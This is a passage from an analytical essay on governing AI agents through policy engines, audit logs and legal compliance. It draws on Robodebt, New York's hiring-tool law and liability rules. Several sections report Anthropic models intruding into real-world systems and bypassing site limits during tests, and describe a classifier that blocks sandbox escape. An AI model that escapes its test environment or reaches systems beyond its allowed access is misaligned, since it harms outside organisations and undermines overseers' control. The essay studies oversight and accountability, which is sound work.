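The first search missed the January intrusion because it left out a set of transcripts from runs that also had internet access. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that staff noticed those transcripts while gathering material to share with METR, an outside evaluator. By then, the record of the intrusion had existed for about seven months.

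In the wider search, software looked for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and Claude then reviewed the 9.2 million flagged transcripts. At one minute each, human review would have taken about 153,000 hours, or roughly a year's work for 85 people. The search found no further cases as severe as the four intrusions. A false tip would not have been that severe, so the result does not show whether Anthropic had already noticed it by September.

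Fortune gives the dates of the tip and the notification but not the date of discovery, so it's unclear how much of the 81 days went to finding the tip and how much to reporting it. The most likely reason for most of the delay is that Anthropic was searching old records for intrusions, while the tip came from an ordinary web exercise that no live monitor stopped.

Many reporting deadlines, including the GDPR's 72 hours and the AI Act's 15 days, start only when an organisation becomes aware of an incident. A lender that never reads its logs could meet every such deadline and still tell its customers months after the incident. The law closes part of this gap by also requiring adequate security and monitoring, so the lender could be at fault for not finding out sooner.

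### Getting somebody to act on a record

Anthropic responded by relying less on reviewing logs afterward. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier that looks for attempts to escape a test environment and for unexpected internet access. When it detects either, it blocks the action before the tool call runs, ends the task and alerts a person. The classifier would probably not have stopped the Philadelphia tip, because the model was supposed to be using live web pages. *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that Anthropic addressed that risk by cutting off live web access for its internal evaluations.

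*From Runtime Records to Legal Findings* draws on control theory to argue that an organisation controls a legal condition only when it can measure it, receives the measurement, has a rule for responding and can intervene. A log supplies at most the first two of these. A lender can't take its service agent offline to avoid reading the logs, but it might decide that if refund refusals for one type of fee double within a week, the head of customer service must review 20 of them by the next day and can suspend the refusal rule.

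The Anthropic case gives this some support, because the company had an enormous archive and still needed somebody to decide what to look for.

### Decisions made before the agent starts

A policy engine enforces the rules it is given, even bad ones. Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2015 to 2019, shows the damage this can do, although it used conventional software rather than an AI agent. The government wanted to recover excess welfare payments. When people did not supply payslips, the software took their annual income from tax records, spread it evenly over 26 fortnights and compared the result with what they had reported.

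If somebody earned A$26,000 in the first half of a year and lost her job in July, the averaging method would treat her as having earned A$1,000 every fortnight, including the fortnights when she earned nothing and was entitled to benefits. It would then calculate a debt she didn't owe.

In 2019 the government conceded in court that a debt calculated this way was invalid. It later agreed to a settlement worth about A$1.8 billion, mostly in refunds and cancelled debts. A royal commission found in 2023 that government lawyers had warned in 2014, before the scheme began, that averaging might be unlawful. If Robodebt had used a policy engine and a tamper-evident log, the government would have had an accurate record of each wrong debt and the rule that produced it.

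The lender faces similar decisions before its credit agent handles any applications. It has to decide whether to use an agent for credit at all, since a simple scoring formula might be enough and be easier to explain. If the agent may read bank statements, it will see payments to doctors and churches, and no access rule can settle whether a lender ought to have that information. An agent tested mostly on salaried applicants may be a poor choice for farmers.

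Nannini and colleagues recommend an inventory that includes the people the agent affects. The policy engine's register is likely to omit some of them. For example, someone who has guaranteed a friend's loan has an interest in how the agent assesses the loan, but may not appear in any tool call.

Organizations also need to decide in advance how they will redress an agent's mistakes. If a lender discovers that its agent wrongly refused 300 applicants, the audit trail can identify them. It can't determine whether the lender owes them an apology, a new assessment or repayment of the extra interest they paid elsewhere, and it doesn't provide the staff or money to do this. The lender may be unable to remedy the harm to someone who lost a house because of the refusal.

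Defenders of policy engines reasonably reply that an engine can at least require these decisions to be made. The lender could have it block any agent whose register entry lacks a named owner, an impact assessment or a complaints procedure. This would catch an agent that somebody launched in a hurry, but the engine would still accept an impact assessment that an employee had copied from another project in ten minutes.

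### Compliance for show

Long before AI agents, scholars worried that organisations could produce every required document without changing how they behave. Kimberly Krawiec, a law professor, argued in *Cosmetic Compliance and the Failure of Negotiated Governance* (2003) that American law often reduces the liability of companies that have compliance programmes, although there was little evidence that such programmes prevent misconduct. This gives companies a reason to buy whatever programme looks convincing to a court. Krawiec also argued that companies and their advisers fill the gaps in vague laws in ways that suit them.

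Kenneth Bamberger's *Technologies of Compliance* (2010) argues that engineers have to interpret a legal duty to turn it into code, and that managers and regulators usually can't see the interpretation. Managers may also come to trust the software's risk measurements and forget the risks it leaves out. Bamberger wanted regulators to take a larger part in shaping and examining such software, but he did not conclude that companies should stop using it.

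In *The Audit Society* (1997), accounting professor Michael Power argued that auditors increasingly examine an organisation's control systems instead of its work, because the systems are easier to examine. In his account, the organisation learns to produce what auditors can check, and the process reassures people even though it may have little connection with what employees do.

All three writers would have reason to worry about a policy engine. It looks impressive in a sales presentation, contains interpretations of the law that few people read, and produces the kind of record that auditors like.

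### New York City's hiring-tool law

New York City's Local Law 144, enforced since July 2023, requires employers that use certain automated hiring tools to get an independent bias audit every year, publish a summary of it, and notify applicants before using the tool. The auditor calculates the rate at which the tool selects people of each sex and ethnic group, then divides each rate by that of the most selected group. If a tool selects 50% of men and 25% of women, the ratio for women is 0.5.

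The law sets no minimum ratio. An employer that publishes a ratio of 0.5 has met the audit requirement, and this law lets it keep using the tool. Other discrimination laws still apply, and the published figure could help an applicant who sues under them.

*Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024) examined how many employers complied with New York City's Local Law 144, which covers automated hiring tools. The researchers and 155 student investigators searched the websites of 391 employers and found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants. The other employers had not necessarily broken the law, because some may not use such tools. The city's rules also limit the law to tools that largely determine the decision, for example because their score outweighs every other factor. Each employer judges this for itself, so an outsider can't distinguish an exempt employer from one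 that is ignoring the law.

The State Comptroller audited the city's enforcement and published the results in December 2025. The city department responsible had received only two complaints in about two years. When the auditors made test calls to the city's helpline, 75% never reached the right department. The department had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, but the auditors reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential cases.

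Relying on complaints was bound to work badly because an applicant who receives no notice doesn't know that a tool scored her. Employers who break the notice rule are therefore the least likely to attract a complaint.

The results only partly support Krawiec's argument. If employers wanted cheap protection, many more than 18 should have posted an audit. They apparently saw little to gain from even appearing to comply, since the city rarely checked, first-time fines were at most $500 and posting a bad ratio might lead to a lawsuit. There is better support for Krawiec's point about vague laws. For *Auditing Work* (2024), Groves, Metcalf and colleagues interviewed 16 people who worked with the law and concluded that the law's unclear definitions had left auditors, vendors and employers to decide what it meant in practice.

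Power's argument also needs some adjustment. The required audit measures a tool's effect on applicants, which is more than most checks of a control system do. The department's review of 32 companies comes closer to the empty ritual that Power described, but another audit, by people with no stake in the department's results, exposed it. The difference between one case and 17 suggests that who checks, and how hard they look, matters at least as much as whether anyone checks.

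The law tests Bamberger's argument most weakly, because it concerns hiring tools rather than compliance software. Still, the audit it requires covers sex, race and ethnicity but not age or disability. An employer with good ratios on the required measures could easily fail to notice that its tool rejects older applicants.

The lender should give outsiders something they can test. A policy engine is harder to fake than a code of conduct, but a lender could still fake one, for example by leaving it in log-only mode except on the day of the audit.

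### Who answers when several companies hold the record

Suppose the lender's agent wrongly refuses a mortgage to a self-employed applicant, who loses her deposit on a house. No company has the full explanation:

| Company | What it can show | What it may be unable to show |
|---|---|---|
| Model maker | Which model version ran and how it differed from the last | What the lender used the model for |
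| Engine vendor | Which version of the engine ran, and its known defects | Whether the lender's rules were right |
| Lender | Its rules, the application, the approval and the complaint | Why the new model judged the same income differently |

Nannini and colleagues explain that when a company builds an agent on another company's model, the EU AI Act regulates the model and the agent separately. The model maker has duties for the model, while the agent's provider and deployer have duties for the system. The Act defines no separate role for a company that sells only a policy engine, so most of what the engine vendor owes the lender comes from their contract.

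The applicant will rightly turn to the lender first, because the lender made the decision. The lender can't shift responsibility to its software any more than Air Canada could, and it can't always rely on the secrecy of a supplier's method. In a 2025 case about automated credit assessment, the EU Court of Justice held that people are entitled to an intelligible explanation of how a company used their data, and that a court or authority must weigh any claim to trade secrecy.

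Suppliers may also be held liable. In *Mobley v. Workday*, Derek Mobley alleged that employers using Workday's hiring software had rejected him more than 100 times because of his race, age and disability. In 2024 a federal judge in California let him sue Workday itself, on the theory that it had acted as the employers' agent. The judge did not decide whether Workday had discriminated against anyone.

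In the EU, the revised Product Liability Directive treats software as a product and applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. A court can order a manufacturer to disclose evidence, and if the manufacturer refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective. This should help someone injured by a faulty AI system, but not the mortgage applicant, because the directive doesn't cover purely financial losses. In 2025, the Commission withdrew a separate AI liability proposal that would have let courts order disclosure of evidence about high-risk systems in a wider range of cases.

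An incident can also happen because knowledge is split between parties. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reports that a misunderstanding between Anthropic and a testing partner left the test environment connected to the internet. The models' instructions described a simulation with no internet access. Better logs would not have corrected the misunderstanding, but testing the connection before the first run might have.

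The lender can reduce these problems by contract. Each supplier should agree to preserve its records when the lender reports a dispute, to hand over the relevant ones within a fixed time, and to give warning before it changes the model or the engine. One person at the lender should be responsible for assembling the answer. The lender could then rehearse by choosing an old refusal and asking every supplier to help reconstruct it within a week. That way, if the model maker can't confirm which version ran, the lender finds out before an applicant's lawyer asks.

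A small lender may lack the bargaining power to get these terms from a large model maker. It then has to decide whether it can defend credit decisions it can't fully explain, and it may have to keep the agent out of those decisions.

### What enforcement makes checkable

A policy engine is still worth using despite these gaps. Before such engines existed, a lender might have promised in a policy document that no software would send credit files to outsiders, but the only ways to check were to read the code or wait for a leak. With an engine, an auditor can test the promise by trying to send a dummy file on each route the engine covers.

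Keeping the policy engine outside the agent is important because, as Kaptein and colleagues point out, checks built into an agent's own code can't be audited, updated or enforced independently of the agent. With an external engine, a lender that uses agents from four suppliers can test a changed limit itself instead of asking each supplier whether it has made the change.

The records also help with work the engine can't do. An employee reviewing the refused fee claims may spot the mistaken 30-day limit, and the loan recommendations provide data for comparing approval rates between groups. The refusals can also inform the decision whether to keep the agent, for example if half of its proposed actions need correction.

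Anthropic's archive shows that a record can be useful long after it is created. The company took about seven months to find the January intrusion, a poor result for the organisation whose system the model had entered. But without the transcript, it would probably never have found the intrusion and could not have notified those affected.
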